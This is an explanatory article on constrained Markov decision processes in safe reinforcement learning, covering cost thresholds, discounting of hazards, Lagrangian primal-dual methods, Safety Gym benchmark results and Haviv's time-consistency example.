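# Constrained Markov decision processes for safety: cost thresholds, start states and the lexicographic alternative

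## What a constrained Markov decision process is, and how it expresses safety

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of choice over time in which an agent collects as much reward as it can while keeping the expected value of another quantity, the cost, within a limit. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the reference that most later work cites. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives at once, including the network engineering goals of short delays, few losses and high throughput.

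Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and reward, adopted the model for safety. In their use, the cost represents harm, such as a fall, a collision or an overheated reactor, and the limit is how much harm the designer will tolerate.

### The model

Without the cost, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, which describe the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. This probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include any information that affects what happens next. For example, if the danger of an overflow depends on how full a tank is, the state has to include the tank's level.

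Each step also brings a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. One run of the process is an episode, and the start distribution $\mu$ gives the probability with which an episode begins in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the future counts: a reward that arrives after $t$ steps has weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 1$ every step has the same weight, which works as long as episodes come to an end. The agent's aim is to maximise

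$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the expectation over the random draw of the starting state, the policy's random choices and the random transitions between states.

A CMDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to each step and a threshold $d$. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

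where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. A policy that meets the threshold is feasible, and so is a threshold that at least one policy meets. With several kinds of harm there are several costs, each with its own threshold.

This is still the standard form. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the same problem, with one discount factor for both sums, and credits it to Altman. Csaba Szepesvári's 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, and Tercan and Ozay's *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reverse the sign and require a second reward to reach at least a certain level. This change makes no difference, but the choice of discount matters more. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds up cost over a fixed number of steps with no discount,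 whereas *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives cost its own discount factor, strictly below 1.

*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) gives an example of how ordinary requirements turn into these terms. A cart with a pole balanced on it has to reach a target on a track, and an obstacle hangs over the track. The pole must never fall or touch the obstacle, and the cart must never run off either end of the track. An upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart has to let the pole tip, pass underneath and recover, which risks dropping the pole. Reaching the target earns a reward of 1. Each of the three prohibitions becomes a separate cost, equal to 1 on a step that breaks it and 0 on any other, and the user picks a threshold for each cost.

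### When expected cost is a probability

The choice of $c$ determines whether the constraint concerns danger and what the threshold means. In the most useful case, $J_c$ is the hazard probability, the chance that an episode ever enters a designated bad state.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, show how to arrange this. They have in mind something like a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure goes too high. They mark certain states as error states and end the agent's control as soon as it reaches one. They then add one further state, an absorbing state that the agent can never leave, and send every finished episode there. An episode that has hit an error state pays a cost of 1, once. All other steps cost nothing. (They levy the charge on the step out of the error state, so that an episode which begins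 in one also pays; for any other episode it makes no difference if the charge falls on the way in.)

The total cost of an episode is therefore 1 if the hazard occurs and 0 if it does not. With no discount, its expectation is

$$J_c(\pi) = 1 \cdot \Pr(\text{hazard}) + 0 \cdot \Pr(\text{no hazard}) = \Pr(\text{hazard}).$$

A threshold of 0.01 now means that, over many episodes, at most one in a hundred may end in the bad state. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) uses the same notion of an error state and describes this definition of risk, but only as groundwork for a different definition, which concerns the risk of known and unknown states.

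The equality depends on each episode incurring a cost only once, but real processes do not always stop at the first violation. Geibel and Wysotzki apply their method to a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, where the tank level and the concentrations in it must stay within fixed intervals. The process can continue after a violation, so they end the episode artificially at the first one, reasoning that further violations do not change whether one has occurred. If the later part of the episode matters for reward, a designer can let it continue and add a flag to the state that records whether a violation has already happened, so that only the first incurs a cost.

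Without such a device, expected cumulative cost can differ from the probability of ever leaving a safe set. Mestres and colleagues consider caps on both, where the second might limit the chance that a drone hits something during a flight. They note that a suitable cost can make the first cap imply the second, but that the two are "not equivalent". This does not contradict Geibel and Wysotzki, whose result concerns one particular cost in a process built to incur it only once.

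### When expected cost is a count

The commonest departure is to charge 1 for every unsafe step and let the episode continue. The undiscounted total is then $N$, the number of violations, and the constraint caps its expectation. What follows for the chance of any violation at all? Since $N$ is at least 1 whenever a violation occurs and never negative,

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] \le d.$$

This is Markov's inequality, and it is useful when $d$ is small. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) relies on it. If the expected number of violations is at most a small risk level, so is the probability of at least one violation.

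The inequality can be very loose. Suppose one policy commits a single violation in one episode out of ten, and another commits a hundred violations in one episode out of a thousand. Both have an expected count of 0.1, but the hazard probability is a hundred times greater under the first. A count cap can also reject a policy that a probability cap with the same threshold would admit. If one episode in 200 goes wrong and each bad episode contains ten violations, the hazard probability is 0.005 and the expected count is 0.05, so with $d = 0.01$ only the count cap rejects the policy.

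When $d$ is 1 or more, the bound is trivial, because no probability exceeds 1. For example, a policy that commits exactly one violation in every episode meets a threshold of 1.

Published work uses thresholds of this size. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) limits dangerous actions to one step in ten, then converts that limit into a threshold on discounted cost by dividing by $1 - \gamma_c$. At a discount of 0.99 this gives $0.1/0.01 = 10$. A policy that takes a dangerous action on a tenth of its steps therefore satisfies the constraint. If those steps fall independently, a 100-step episode has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of containing no dangerous action. A limit on frequency may be right for wear on a machine or brief discomfort to a passenger, but it is useless for an explosion.

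Counting violations is still useful because a count gives the learning agent a finer signal than a pass or fail. Belzner and Wirsing (2021) count them for this reason in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, but they require the total cost to be zero with at least a stated probability, rather than limiting the average count. Since the total is zero exactly when no state in the episode violates the rule, their requirement is again a limit on the hazard probability.

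### What discounting does to a late hazard

Both the equality and the inequality above assume that cost is undiscounted. Much of reinforcement learning uses a discount factor below 1, partly because it keeps infinite sums finite and lets standard algorithms converge. Discounting is often harmless for reward, but applying it to a hazard changes what the threshold means.

A single cost of 1 at step $\tau$ adds $\gamma_c^\tau$ to the discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hazard at step 10 adds about 0.90, and a hazard at step 100 adds about 0.37. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity for a desired event, the agent's safe arrival in a target set, where the only nonzero term in the sum is the discount factor raised to the arrival time.

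A policy that leads the agent into the hazard with certainty at step 500 has a hazard probability of 1, but its discounted cost is $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$, so it is feasible under a threshold of 0.01. The same is true of any policy that certainly reaches the hazard at step 459 or later. A policy with a 2 per cent chance of the hazard at step 1, and no danger afterwards, has a discounted cost of 0.0198 and is infeasible.

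*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) gives an exact account of what the discounted figure measures. With a cost that the agent pays at most once, the proof there shows that

$$J_c(\pi) = 1 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h \Pr(\text{still safe through step } h).$$

The sum is a weighted average over horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first hundred horizons carry about 63 per cent of the weight, and those from step 500 onward carry less than 1 per cent. The discounted cost is also the probability that the hazard arrives before a random stopping time, when the process has a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step. This is the hazard probability for the agent's task if the task really ends that way, but if the episode will run to step 500, it is the hazard probability for a different and much shorter task.

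Berducci and Grosu recommend reading a discounted threshold as a probability to aid intuition, but note that the cost reflects the probability of failure discounted over time. The discounting hardly matters for short episodes. If an episode can last at most $T$ steps, a hazard within it adds at least $\gamma_c^T$ to the discounted cost, so a threshold $d$ guarantees a hazard probability of at most $d/\gamma_c^T$. With ten steps and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is about a tenth higher than $d$. With 500 steps, a designer who wants to guarantee a hazard probability of at most 0.01 has to set the threshold at about 0.000066. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* similarly claims that its discounted constraint controls the chance of a violation only if the discount factor is high enough and the horizon short enough.

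Geibel and Wysotzki proposed a compromise. They observe that the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk and gives more weight to errors in the near future. They suggest discounting the risk during learning, to keep the algorithm from oscillating, and maintaining a second, undiscounted estimate to check against the threshold. In a grid world of 36 squares, with a discount of 0.9 for reward, this produced the same policy as learning with the undiscounted risk. That is a mild test, since errors there are only a few steps away. The second estimate still shows when a late hazard puts the risk over the threshold, even if learning gives such hazards little weight. Another remedy is to use a separate discount for cost that is close to 1. At 0.9999, a certain hazard at step 500 counts as 0.95. However, using different discounts for reward and cost makes the problem harder to solve.

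### An average over episodes and over starts

Even when the hazard probability is exact and undiscounted, constraining it limits how often the hazard occurs over many episodes but does not rule it out in the next one. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process that must stay below a maximum temperature. A CMDP assigns a penalty to the hot region and limits the expected penalty, so individual violations remain possible and only their average over many episodes is controlled. Similarly, if the hazard probability equals a threshold of 0.01, then on average 99 of every 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 1, a hundred times the threshold.

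When costs build up gradually, it is easier to miss that a limit on average cost lets some episodes exceed it. A robot limited to an average of ten units of wear per episode may accumulate two in most episodes and sixty in a few, and still average less than ten. One response is to constrain the distribution of the total cost instead of its mean. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires an episode's discounted cost to stay within its budget with probability at least $1-\delta$, so at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes can be expected to exceed the budget. For a one-off hazard with no discount, the total cost can only be 0 or 1, so any budget from 0 up to (but not including) 1 gives the ordinary cap on hazard probability, with $\delta$ as the threshold.

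The average also runs over starting states. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, takes the expectation of cost over the initial state as well as over the noise in the process. Tercan and Ozay write out the consequence: for a fixed policy, expected cost is linear in the start distribution. If $J_c^\pi(s)$ is the expected cost from start $s$, then

$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_s \mu(s)\, J_c^\pi(s) \le d,$$

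and a low cost from one start can make up for a high cost from another.

Every comparison that follows uses the same small example, with invented numbers. An agent has to reach a destination. It starts at either A or B, and from each it can take a safe route or a fast one.

| Start | Route | Hazard probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 0.01 | 4 |
| A | fast | 0.05 | 10 |
| B | safe | 0.10 | 4 |
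| B | fast | 0.20 | 10 |

The hazard is a single bad event that ends the episode, and its cost is not discounted, so expected cost equals the probability of the hazard. Each reward figure is an average over all episodes on that route, including those that end in the hazard. The minimal hazard, the lowest probability any policy can achieve, is 0.01 from A and 0.10 from B. The safe route from B is twice as dangerous as the fast route from A.

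Suppose the two starts are equally likely and the agent always takes the safe route. Its expected cost is $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.055$. This satisfies a threshold of 0.06, even though every episode from B carries a hazard of 0.10. Geibel and Wysotzki use a stricter constraint than the usual CMDP. They average the reward over starting states but require the hazard from each of those states to stay below the threshold. Under that rule, the agent could not meet a threshold of 0.06, because no policy keeps the hazard from B that low.

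A designer looking at this table has three options. The first is to cap the average, so that the agent may pursue reward in any way that keeps expected cost, over all starts together, at or below $d$. The second is to let the limit depend on the agent's state or path. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by deriving a new limit for each action from the unspent budget and the time left. The third is to rank safety strictly above reward, so that the policy with the lower hazard is always preferred and reward decides only between policies whose hazards are exactly equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives this ranking a foundation in axioms about rational preference.

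## The case for a cap on expected cost

A cap on average cost can be easier for a designer to specify than a single reward that covers everything. Someone who commissions a delivery robot may be able to say how many collisions are tolerable in ten thousand trips, but will find it much harder to say how many deliveries one collision is worth. A single reward requires the designer to supply that exchange rate. In a CMDP, the designer supplies the tolerable number of collisions and the algorithm works out the exchange rate.

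OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing safe learning, illustrates the case for a cap with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm can then raise the fine until the car's collisions fall to that rate.

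### A level of risk in place of a penalty

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) points out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the penalty that will produce it. A designer can only choose a penalty, run the learning algorithm and look at the result. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

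In the running example, suppose that every episode starts at A and the designer wants a hazard probability of at most 0.03. With a penalty of $\lambda$ units of reward per unit of hazard probability, the safe route is worth $4 - 0.01\lambda$ and the fast route is worth $10 - 0.05\lambda$. These are equal at $\lambda = 150$. Below 150, the agent always takes the fast route, with a hazard probability of 0.05, and above 150 it always takes the safe route, with a hazard probability of 0.01.

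A designer who guesses a penalty of 200 gets the safe route. If the reward on the fast route later rises from 10 to 16, the break-even penalty rises to 300, and with the penalty still at 200 the agent takes the fast route every time. A cap of 0.03 sets the same limit on expected cost before and after the change.

A cap also works as a risk budget. A threshold of 0.03 per trip allows an average of 300 accidents in 10,000 trips, a figure that an insurer or a regulator can discuss without knowing anything about the reward. Budgets for different hazards can be added together. If a designer caps fire, collision and falls at 0.01 each, the chance that at least one occurs cannot exceed 0.03.

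Ray and colleagues also conjecture that keeping the cost separate from the reward will make costs easier to learn and to carry over between tasks. A cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. They discuss the objection that a designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. The designer then doesn't have to write the cost by hand, but a learned cost can still be wrong.

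Below the threshold, the agent can trade safety for reward. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost does not make the system meaningfully safer, and that the threshold marks this point. This argument fits a noise limit better than a hazard probability, because reducing the hazard from 0.03 to 0.01 per trip prevents 200 accidents in 10,000 trips. For such a hazard, the threshold is the level of risk the designer has decided to accept.

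### Occupancy measures and the linear program

An algorithm can work out the exchange rate because a finite CMDP is a linear program in disguise. A linear program maximises a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities, and fast methods exist for solving one. What makes the problem linear is a change of variable, from the policy to its occupancy measure. For a given policy, $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ during an episode, where a visit at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$:

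$$x(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Some authors multiply this by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries add up to 1. In either form, both totals in the CMDP become simple sums:

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of a policy. The visits have to balance, in that the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere else. With that condition, the whole problem is

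$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\;& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\;& \sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s,\\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d.
\end{aligned}$$

The solution gives the policy directly. In state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. Altman's book is the standard reference for this program, and researchers still build on it. For example, *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) uses the same formulation to derive its results on learning.

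From start A, the linear program has only two variables if we treat each route as a single action with its hazard probability as the cost. The balance condition is then $x_{\text{safe}} + x_{\text{fast}} = 1$, and the task is to maximise $4x_{\text{safe}} + 10x_{\text{fast}}$ while keeping $0.01x_{\text{safe}} + 0.05x_{\text{fast}}$ at or below 0.03. In the best solution, the agent takes each route half the time, which gives a hazard probability of exactly 0.03 and an expected reward of 7.

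The program in this form needs the same discount for reward and cost, because it computes both sums from a single set of visit counts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 theorem by Eugene Feinberg showing that with many different discounts, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

An expected cost equals a hazard probability only without discounting, so the linear program must also work at $\gamma = 1$. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, proved that it does under some technical conditions. If the program has an optimal solution, its value equals the best any policy can achieve under the constraints, and some policy that depends only on the current state achieves it.

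### Why the current state is enough

Under a cap on expected cost, an agent gains nothing by tracking its past costs and growing more careful as it uses up its budget. Any policy, even one that remembers the whole past, has an occupancy measure $x$. We can use $x$ to define a second, memoryless policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. With a discount below 1, the new policy's balance equations have only one solution. The original $x$ satisfies them, so it is also the new policy's occupancy measure. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected cost.

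Suppose a delivery robot returns to its depot after every trip and, half the time, finds another parcel waiting. One policy takes the fast road on the first trip and the slow road on all later ones. On average, it makes one fast trip and one slow trip per episode. Another policy chooses the road by a fair coin toss before each trip, and it also averages one of each. If wear depends only on the road, both policies have the same expected wear.

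Only the two robots' averages have to match. The first makes exactly one fast trip in every episode, while the second may make none or several, so they can differ in how often total wear exceeds a given limit. A designer who wants to constrain the chance of exceeding a budget may therefore need a policy that remembers how much of the budget it has used. If a hazard can happen only once, its expected cost is its probability, and a memoryless policy is enough.

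### Why the agent may have to randomise

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a CMDP may not. From start A, only two policies avoid randomising. With a threshold of 0.03, always taking the fast route breaks the constraint, and always taking the safe route earns 4, compared with 7 for the even mix. At a threshold of 0.049, always taking the fast route still breaks the constraint, but an agent can take it 97.5 per cent of the time and earn 9.85, while an agent that may not randomise still earns 4. Szepesvári gives a similar two-state example and concludes that banning randomisation can reduce the reward by as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst.

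With $n$ constraints, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. The linear program has one balance equation per state and $n$ caps, and it always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero entries than equations and caps combined. Every state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero entry, which leaves at most $n$ extra entries, and each state where the policy randomises uses at least one of them. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar result for infinitely many states, where some optimal policy needs at most $n$ more actions than a policy that never randomises.

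With a single cap on hazard, the agent randomises in at most one state. Suppose it meets several risky shortcuts in an episode and they hardly affect one another. It should take those that offer the most reward per unit of hazard until the budget runs low. The last one may carry more hazard than the remaining budget allows, so the agent takes it only some of the time. This is an argument for the cap, because the agent takes risks where they bring the most reward for the hazard.

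Randomising also has drawbacks. When the agent at A chooses the fast route, that trip has a hazard of 0.05. The policy is feasible only because the cap applies to an average over the agent's random choices as well as over chance events in the environment. Szepesvári notes that randomised decisions are hard to justify to customers and raise questions of accountability and explanation in applications such as autonomous driving. Controlling the pseudorandom numbers can make a decision reproducible, but it does not explain why the agent took one passenger by the riskier route.

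A designer who insists on a policy that never randomises loses the fast solution method. Feinberg proved that it is NP-hard to check whether any such policy meets a set of constraints. His proof, which Szepesvári retells, uses the problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, which is known to be hard. The points become states, the links become actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves a chosen starting point. If there are $N$ points, an agent that follows such a round trip leaves the starting point every $N$ steps, so its discounted reward is $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. Two opposing constraints can force the reward to equal this value, and a policy that never randomises can achieve it only by making the round trip. A fast method for checking whether such a policy exists would therefore solve the network problem. The proof needs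 two constraints, so it does not apply to a single cap. In that case, a designer can check feasibility by solving an ordinary MDP for the policy with the lowest expected cost and comparing that cost with the threshold.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Between thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05, the best expected reward from A is $4 + 150(d - 0.01)$. Going from the safe route to the fast one adds 6 to the reward and 0.04 to the hazard probability, a ratio of $6/0.04 = 150$. This ratio is the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best expected reward rises as the threshold is loosened. If the designer loosens the threshold from 0.03 to 0.04, the agent gains 1.5 units of reward. The designer can use this figure to check the threshold, which is too high if 1.5 units of reward don't justify one more accident in a hundred trips.

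To find the price, the algorithm folds the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

in which the agent pays $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the threshold and receives as much for each unit below it. At a threshold of 0.03, the safe route from A gives $4 + 0.02\lambda$ and the fast route $10 - 0.02\lambda$. An agent that picks whichever is larger does worst at $\lambda = 150$, where both give 7. This is also the best reward under the cap.

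Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use the fact that these two numbers are equal whenever some policy stays strictly below the threshold. They also show that the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is at most the reward lost by switching from the optimal policy to that safer one, divided by the safer policy's margin below the threshold. At A, always taking the safe route loses 3 units of reward and leaves a margin of 0.02. The upper limit is therefore $3/0.02 = 150$, which equals the multiplier in this case.

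Szepesvári shows that an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$ does not replace the cap, even when the right multiplier is known. With the penalty fixed at 150, both routes from A are worth 2.5, and so is every mixture of them. The agent has no reason to prefer the even mix to the fast route, which breaks the constraint, or to the safe route, which gives up 3 units of reward. The fast route is strictly better at a penalty of 149, and the safe route is strictly better at 151. No fixed penalty makes the even mix the only best policy.

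A fixed penalty on cost may fail to produce the best policy under a cap when that policy has to randomise. For any fixed penalty the problem is an ordinary MDP, so some policy that never randomises is among the best, and in these cases that policy either exceeds the cap or earns less reward than the cap allows. The penalty therefore has to remain adjustable while the agent learns. Ding and colleagues warn against assuming that a fixed penalty can replace the cap, a mistake known as the scalarization fallacy. This strengthens the case for the cap, because it can express an aim that no single reward on the same states and actions can.

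### Learning the multiplier

A learning agent usually does not know the transition probabilities, and may face far too many states for a linear program. Instead, primal-dual learning adjusts the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the expected cost $\hat J_c$ from these episodes.
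3. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, using $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.
4. Update the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat J_c - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The penalty weight on cost rises when the agent's expected cost is above the threshold and falls when it is below, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weight.

Suppose the agent at A starts with $\lambda = 100$ and a step size of 1,000, and switches fully to the better route each time. It first takes the fast route, whose hazard is 0.02 over the threshold, so $\lambda$ rises by 20 each round, to 120, 140 and then 160. At 160, the agent prefers the safe route, whose hazard is 0.02 under the threshold, so $\lambda$ falls back to 140 and the agent returns to the fast route. From then on, $\lambda$ alternates between 140 and 160, and the agent alternates between the two routes.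 Averaged over these rounds, the hazard is 0.03 and the reward is 7, as they should be. But if the designer stops training and installs the latest policy, its hazard will be either 0.05 or 0.01.

Szepesvári blames the relative speeds of the policy and multiplier updates. He says almost all papers on learning in CMDPs that use two speeds update the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, as in this example, and argues that this keeps the policy swinging between extremes. He recommends updating the policy more slowly than the multiplier. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, where the agent had to take the less rewarding action at least half the time. With slower policy updates, the policy oscillated but slowly converged to taking each action half the time. When he reversed the speeds, it kept oscillating. He had not seen a complete proof that the recommended method works.

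Ding and colleagues object to guarantees that hold only for an average of past results or a mixture of past policies, which can hide this kind of swing. They prove that the latest policy itself converges under two new methods that change the policy and the price at the same speed. One adds a small bonus for randomness to the agent's objective, so that the policy responds gradually to the price. For example, if the agent at A receives a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice (a standard measure of randomness), raising the price from 150 to 151 lowers the chance of the fast route from 50 to 49 per cent. Without the bonus, that chance would fall to zero. They can also tighten the constraint slightly to ensure that the final policy satisfies the original constraint.

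Lagrangian methods penalise expected cost with a multiplier that is adjusted during training. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely until the multiplier has risen far enough. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) make this criticism in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, noting that Lagrangian methods give little assurance about the policies the agent follows during training. Unsafe behaviour does no harm in a simulator, but it can cause real accidents when a robot learns in a factory.

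### What caps achieve in simulation

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam and colleagues (2017) derived a policy update that in theory improves reward and satisfies the constraint at every step. Their practical algorithm, CPO, approximates this update. CPO trained neural networks with thousands of parameters on simulated control tasks while approximately satisfying the constraints.

Ray and colleagues then compared CPO with primal-dual learning on Safety Gym. In its 18 constrained environments, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and the constraint caps the expected undiscounted total per episode. It therefore limits the expected number of unsafe steps rather than the chance of a collision. The comparison used two common learning methods,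 PPO and TRPO, each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. The figures in the table are relative to unconstrained PPO and averaged over all 18 environments, with three training runs in each.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the threshold | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
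| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

As its supporters claim, the multiplier removed about 97 per cent or more of the excess cost without anyone having to choose a penalty by hand. The agents earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained reward, though we can't tell from these figures how much of that loss was unavoidable under the cap. CPO kept far more of the reward but remained well above the threshold, which OpenAI described as overturning a previous result in the field. The last column supports the worry about training. Over all of training, even the agents that ended up close to the threshold took unsafe steps at about a quarter of the rate of an agent that ignored cost.

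More recent work attributes part of the remaining trouble to how agents estimate cost. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the future costs that agents predicted with the true values, obtained by averaging over 1,000 episodes. They found that CPO and PID Lagrangian, a refined multiplier method, both consistently underestimated cost during training.

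An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to underestimate that action's cost, because the lowest estimate is often the one that error has lowered most. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.05, and each estimate is independently 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates then averages 0.045.

An error of this kind lets an agent exceed the cap while its own estimates stay within it. If the agent at A estimated the fast route's hazard at 0.04 instead of 0.05, it would take that route two thirds of the time to reach an estimated overall hazard of 0.03, and the true hazard would be about 0.037. A multiplier that responds to counted accidents would eventually correct this, but only after the accidents had happened.

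Gao and colleagues' method keeps a memory of unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them, with a correction to stop the estimates from rising too far. In their experiments, it significantly reduced violations, with reward comparable to that of existing methods.

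## The case for limits that follow the state or the path

A cap on expected cost limits an average over everything that could happen from the start of an episode. Once the episode is under way, some of those things can no longer happen, yet the optimal policy still accounts for them. Critics who want the limit to depend on the state or the path accept that safety should be a constraint, but they object to setting one limit on the average at the start and applying it whatever state the agent reaches.

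### Haviv's example

The operations researcher Moshe Haviv published the standard example in 1996. Chong, Miller and Adaska reproduce it and answer it at length in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The process runs forever, so the cost is the long-run share of time it spends in bad states, instead of a total. The expected value of this share must not exceed 0.125.

The process starts in state $x$ and moves with equal probability to chain 1 or state $y$. Chain 1 is a group of states that the process cannot leave, and the process spends 0.2 of its time there in bad states. The agent makes its only decision in state $y$. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, which pays \$10 a step. Action $b$ leads to chain 3, which pays \$20 a step and has a bad-state frequency of 0.1.

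If the agent chooses $b$, the expected frequency is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which exceeds the cap of 0.125. Chain 1 alone contributes 0.1, which leaves 0.025 for the branch through $y$. That branch has probability one half, so the frequency after $y$ can be at most 0.05. Chain 2 meets this limit and chain 3 does not, so the agent has to choose $a$. If the process had started at $y$, chain 3's frequency of 0.1 would have met the cap, and the agent would have chosen $b$ for twice the reward.

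Haviv complained that this violates Bellman's principle, on which most methods for solving MDPs rely. In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it can reach, so an algorithm can work backwards from the end without tracking how the agent reached each state. In Haviv's problem, the right action at $y$ depends on whether the process came through $x$, even though the cap is 0.125 either way.

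### The residual constraint

Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at $y$, for a problem with a different cap. Suppose that the policy reaches $y$ at a given time with probability $p$, and that its expected frequency is $J_{\text{other}}$ in the cases where it is somewhere else at that time. The original cap requires

$$p\,J_y + (1-p)\,J_{\text{other}} \le d,$$

so the cap that remains at $y$ is

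$$d_y = \frac{d - (1-p)\,J_{\text{other}}}{p}.$$

In Haviv's example this is $(0.125 - 0.1)/0.5 = 0.05$. The journey from $x$ to $y$ has "spent" 0.075 of the allowance. Under some technical conditions, Chong and colleagues prove that the original policy is optimal for the problem that starts at $y$ with this residual constraint. They also show that the Lagrange multiplier stays the same at every state the policy reaches, so the price of cost never changes and only the cap has to be adjusted. (The formula is for long-run frequencies, in which the steps before $y$ carry no weight. With a total cost, the agent would also have to subtract what it had paid on the way.)

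This makes Bellman's principle hold mathematically, but Chong and colleagues suspect that it would not satisfy Haviv. The residual cap at $y$ depends on the frequency in chain 1, which the process can no longer enter. They quote Alexander Shapiro, who works on optimisation under uncertainty and defines time consistency as the requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios that we already know cannot happen in the future. By that standard the agent at $y$ makes the wrong choice, because it gives up \$10 a step to make up for trouble in runs that entered chain 1.

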